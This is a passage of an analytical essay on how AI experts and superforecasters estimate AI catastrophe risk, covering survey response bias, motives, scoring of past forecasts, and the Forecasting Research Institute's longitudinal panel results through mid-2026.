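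None of this shows that the worried groups are wrong. Someone might study AI risk with an open mind, conclude that it is serious, and then take a job in AI safety. A field full of such people would be worried because its members had studied the risk. To distinguish this from the case of the 1,000 students, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they chose a career and follow them for years, which none of these surveys did. Grace and colleagues found that senior AI researchers gave about the same chance of an extremely bad outcome as junior ones. This gives no sign that long experience in AI research makes people much more or less worried, although the survey compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

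Selection can also occur through who answers a survey. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, so most people did not know they would face questions about extinction. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as people in general, and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so these differences in response rates do not all bias the results in the same direction.

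Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey. She told Scientific American that it probably attracted more junior people and those keen to be heard, and that its organizers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The finding on seniority partly addresses her first point. Her second is fair, because researchers who study present harms might have given different answers. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 responded, and two people's reasons included disapproval of what such research might lead to.

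### Money and friends

People who work for AI companies have a reason to play down the danger, since their salaries and shares depend on continued development, but survey evidence that they do so is weak. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to say that others overstate the risks, with average scores of 3.57 and 3.27 on a five-point scale, but there were too few people from industry for this difference to mean much. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was at least 5% among both academics and people in industry.

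Many company employees have also made public statements that seem to go against their financial interests. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how leading researchers' estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher alarmed the public after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of the leading companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They warned of a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

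So a financial stake in AI does not stop people from worrying about it. But the signers did not call for an immediate slowdown, and the measures they endorsed would cover every company at the frontier, so employees could sign without expecting their own company to fall behind. Signers also did not have to give probabilities, and their signatures don't show what colleagues who chose not to sign believe. Talk of great danger can also help a company by advertising how powerful its products are.

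People who warn about AI have interests too. Some depend on grants for work on AI risk, and some have books to sell. AI Impacts has received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, and critics told Scientific American that this might have influenced its questions. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so her group has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents, to encourage a wider range of people to take part. The same concern applies to Field, who was funded by an AI safety fellowship, and to Soares, who helped study the effect of his own talk. Both published results that did not help their cause. Field reported that warnings barely changed people's minds, and Soares reported that none of the self-described experts became more worried.

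Friendships may matter as much as money, and they are harder to measure. In the 2022 tournament, experts were much more likely than superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. In the 2023 collaboration, each side expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. But friends share information as well as approval, so friends who agree may have persuaded one another with good arguments.

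Following people who change jobs would be a better test. If money keeps company employees' estimates down, those who leave should raise theirs more than similar colleagues who stay. If grants and friends keep estimates up in AI safety, people who leave that field should lower theirs. None of these surveys followed people between jobs or compared estimates with people's shares, grants and friendships. For now, evidence about motives consists mostly of claims like Coxon's about what people at AI companies say in private.

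## Whether events move estimates that argument did not

Experts who can't persuade one another may still change their minds in response to events. By the summer of 2025, events had settled 38 of the shorter-range questions from the 2022 tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

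| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The four results together may provide little more evidence than one of them, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all four. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of 65.

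The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. That may be partly because people who expect a technology to matter are more likely to specialize in it.

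Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between an average forecaster and one who is more accurate than 57% of the others.

### Why a good record does not yet settle the argument about 2100

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had given similar estimates for 2100, outsiders would have had some reason to trust those estimates. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, however, so the institute could have missed a modest link.

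Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Simply predicting no change beat the typical participant, and so did extending the current trend. Someone who usually expects little change will therefore do well on such questions in most years, whether or not a disaster is coming.

The absence of a disaster so far is very weak evidence about who is right. In 2022 AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. If each group had spread its risk evenly over the 78 years, the chance of a catastrophe in the first three years would have been about 0.5% for the experts and 0.1% for the superforecasters. Three years without a catastrophe would then be only 1.004 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

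The AI questions have a different limitation, because they tested what AI would be able to do, not its effects on people. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that good forecasters of AI owe their reputations to a period when technical progress mattered most. They did well by taking seriously the straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early forecast by Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant, but most of his political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts failed. Whether powerful AI kills anyone will depend partly on governments, companies and voters, so a record of forecasting test scores covers only part of the question.

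Questions due in 2030 will provide more evidence. For one of them, which is still about capability, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts put it at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

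### A panel that answers every month

To find out whether forecasters have changed their minds, researchers have to keep questioning the same people, because scoring old forecasts shows only who was right. The institute began doing this in June 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of roughly monthly surveys that it plans to run for at least three years.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year and superforecasters up to $1,000, and the institute gives prizes for accurate forecasts and well-explained ones.

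Panelists answer five or six questions at a time, working alone rather than in teams, and nobody asks them to persuade each other. They can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute reports the results, so they learn something about their peers' views, though much less than in the tournament.

The panel is also less dominated by people who study existential risk. Under a deliberately broad definition, 28% of the experts who responded had some tie to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute first set out to survey. Giving these respondents less weight did not meaningfully change the overall results.

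Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement. For questions about quantities, experts gave a central estimate and a range. The total variance of all these forecasts can then be split in two:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central estimates

Across all such questions, uncertainty within experts' own forecasts accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the middle half of the experts gave central estimates between 9% and 30%. A typical expert gave a range of 9% to 28%, which she thought had an even chance of containing the answer. About half of the experts' central estimates therefore fell within a typical colleague's range.

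That disagreement is much milder than the one in the 2023 collaboration. However, the split covers only questions on which panelists gave ranges, not single probabilities, such as the chance of a catastrophe, on which experts could be much further apart. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that a mathematics institute selected in 2000. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at about 30% or less, and another quarter at about 81% or more. Many of those with low forecasts doubted that current AI had the necessary creativity. Disagreement was also greater for later years. On work hours, it accounted for 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030.

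Murphy and colleagues found few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, although they expected slightly less progress. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people in the same profession.

### How a forecast of votes became a probability

One early survey question asked the panel what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description of AI progress, such as "slow" or "rapid", as the best match for what had happened. The first version of the report mistakenly presented the answers as the probability of each outcome, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

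The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The share she expects on average is:

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

She could therefore write about 23% while giving rapid progress only a 10% chance. If she instead gave the share she thought most likely, she would write 15%.

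Bouchard (2025) pointed out the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, and credits another user, titotal, with persuading the institute that it was an error. The corrected report states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute had asked panelists to predict votes because it could eventually score those predictions, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. That was a reasonable aim, but nobody can recover the panelists' own probabilities from their answers, and some panelists may have misread the question in the same way as the report did.

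Bouchard also objected to the description of slow progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher. Bouchard considered this AGI or close to it, and worried that calling it "slow" would push people toward high forecasts. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that some people held the opposite view, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree about what AI can do today may also disagree about what new results show.

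### Nine months of events

The panel almost immediately underestimated AI progress, as the 2022 participants had. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so this was a small gain in absolute terms. The four leading models had together already solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five. But the result came five years early, and only a few months after the institute had reported that forecasters kept underestimating AI.

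The best evidence on whether AI progress changes minds comes from a question that the panel answered in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is level 10, the top of the scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

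| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between superforecasters and public | 0.32 | 0.64 | +0.32 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, although nobody had assigned either group to persuade the other. In 2025 superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely outcome. By 2026 they most often chose level 8, as the experts did.

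Superforecasters and experts both raised their estimates, which suggests that they were responding to something other than each other's figures, most likely AI progress itself. If the groups had only been moving toward each other, the experts, who started higher, would have lowered their estimates. Superforecasters also moved by more than the whole original gap, and people usually move far less than that in response to advice. The survey can't separate the effect of the new systems from that of the articles and arguments people read about them, because everyone was exposed to both.

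The rise in each group is probably real, but the narrowing between them could be chance. Most of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. At most 60 of them were superforecasters. The gap between the groups shrank by only 0.19 points, and with so much individual movement and so few superforecasters, the margin of error on that change is roughly a quarter of a point.

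Over the same nine months, members of the public hardly changed their forecasts, so the gap between them and the superforecasters doubled. They may have followed AI less closely or been less impressed by what they saw. A public event brings people's forecasts closer together only if they notice it and take it to mean roughly the same thing.

The change among experts also corresponds to only weak evidence. They had given a 32% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium, and in 2026 they gave 35%, which multiplies their odds by about 1.1.

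The two groups now largely agree about what AI will be able to do. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The tournament used different definitions and many of the participants were different, so comparing the dates does not show how far anyone moved, but superforecasters as a group no longer seem skeptical about AI progress.

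### Risk if progress is rapid

The importance scale does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. One person could choose level 10 because they expect AI to cure most diseases, and another because they expect it to kill everyone. Superforecasters had come close to the experts on how much AI would matter, but in the same survey more of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (69.8%, compared with 57.5% of experts).

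The next survey, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, asked panelists directly for the chance that an AI-related disaster would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They answered for a future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one in which it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts.

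| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts therefore think that the danger depends heavily on AI's abilities, but that even AI as good as the best humans would most likely not cause a catastrophe this century. An expert who agrees with both medians for 2100, considers the two futures equally likely and ignores anything in between would have an overall estimate of 6%. If progress proved rapid, her estimate would rise to 10%, which multiplies her odds by only 1.7. In 2022 the odds that AI experts and superforecasters gave to an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of 6.3. Even if events settled every question about the speed of AI progress, most of a gap that size could remain.

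The institute's written summary covers only the experts' medians for catastrophe. It does not describe how widely the experts differed or whether superforecasters still gave much lower figures, so the convergence on importance may not extend to risk. There is reason to doubt that it does, because when the institute asked some of the 2022 participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, most of the gap in their estimates of extinction remained.

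Superforecasters are now more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. The people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment had similarly expected serious accidents but doubted that these would grow into a permanent loss of control.

The panelists' written reasons suggest that they still disagree about this. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first. They also disagreed about how to count AI's share of the danger. Some thought AI was becoming so pervasive that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that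 didn't involve it, while others thought the main other causes were large risks themselves.

In a survey that summer on the benefits of AI, many panelists expected even a world with very capable AI to be fairly ordinary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that if progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050. That is more than double the recent rate, but far below the growth Christiano described in *Takeoff Speeds*. The median expert saw only a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach 10% or more. Panelists also expected average life satisfaction to stay almost flat, at about 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

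Someone who expects AI of this kind to transform the economy within a few years would find these forecasts strange. That person and the median panelist could agree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about how much it will change the world over the following 20 years.

### Why the 2022 and 2026 figures don't show a trend

Experts' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in the 2022 tournament and 10%, assuming rapid progress, in 2026. These figures don't show that experts became slightly less worried, or that four years of events had no effect on their views.

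Both figures use nearly the same threshold for a catastrophe, but the 12% covered every way AI might develop, while the 10% applies only if AI reaches the level of the best humans by 2030. An expert with the 2026 medians for both futures would have an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely she thought each future was. That would be a fall from 12%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

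The two groups of forecasters also differed. The 12% came from AI specialists in a tournament about existential risk, while the 2026 panel includes economists and many policy specialists, and the institute weights their answers to match the wider group they are meant to represent. Tournament participants gave their final figures after months of argument, while panelists typically spend less than an hour on a survey that also covers several other subjects.

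To measure a change in risk estimates, the institute would have to ask the same people the same question about catastrophe again, as it did with the scale of importance. If it also asked how likely they think rapid progress is, researchers could tell a forecaster who has become more worried about capable AI from one who only expects it sooner.

### Opposite readings of the same news

Panelists already read some events in opposite ways. In the survey on risk, they estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Anthropic had recently chosen to withhold its Mythos model from the public. Forecasters who expected early restrictions took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. Those who expected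 later restrictions argued that governments would have less need to act if companies withheld models voluntarily.

On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as a restriction on release, because both models were already out. People who had predicted early government action could reasonably see the order as support for their view, and so could people who had predicted that governments would control how people use AI rather than whether companies release it.
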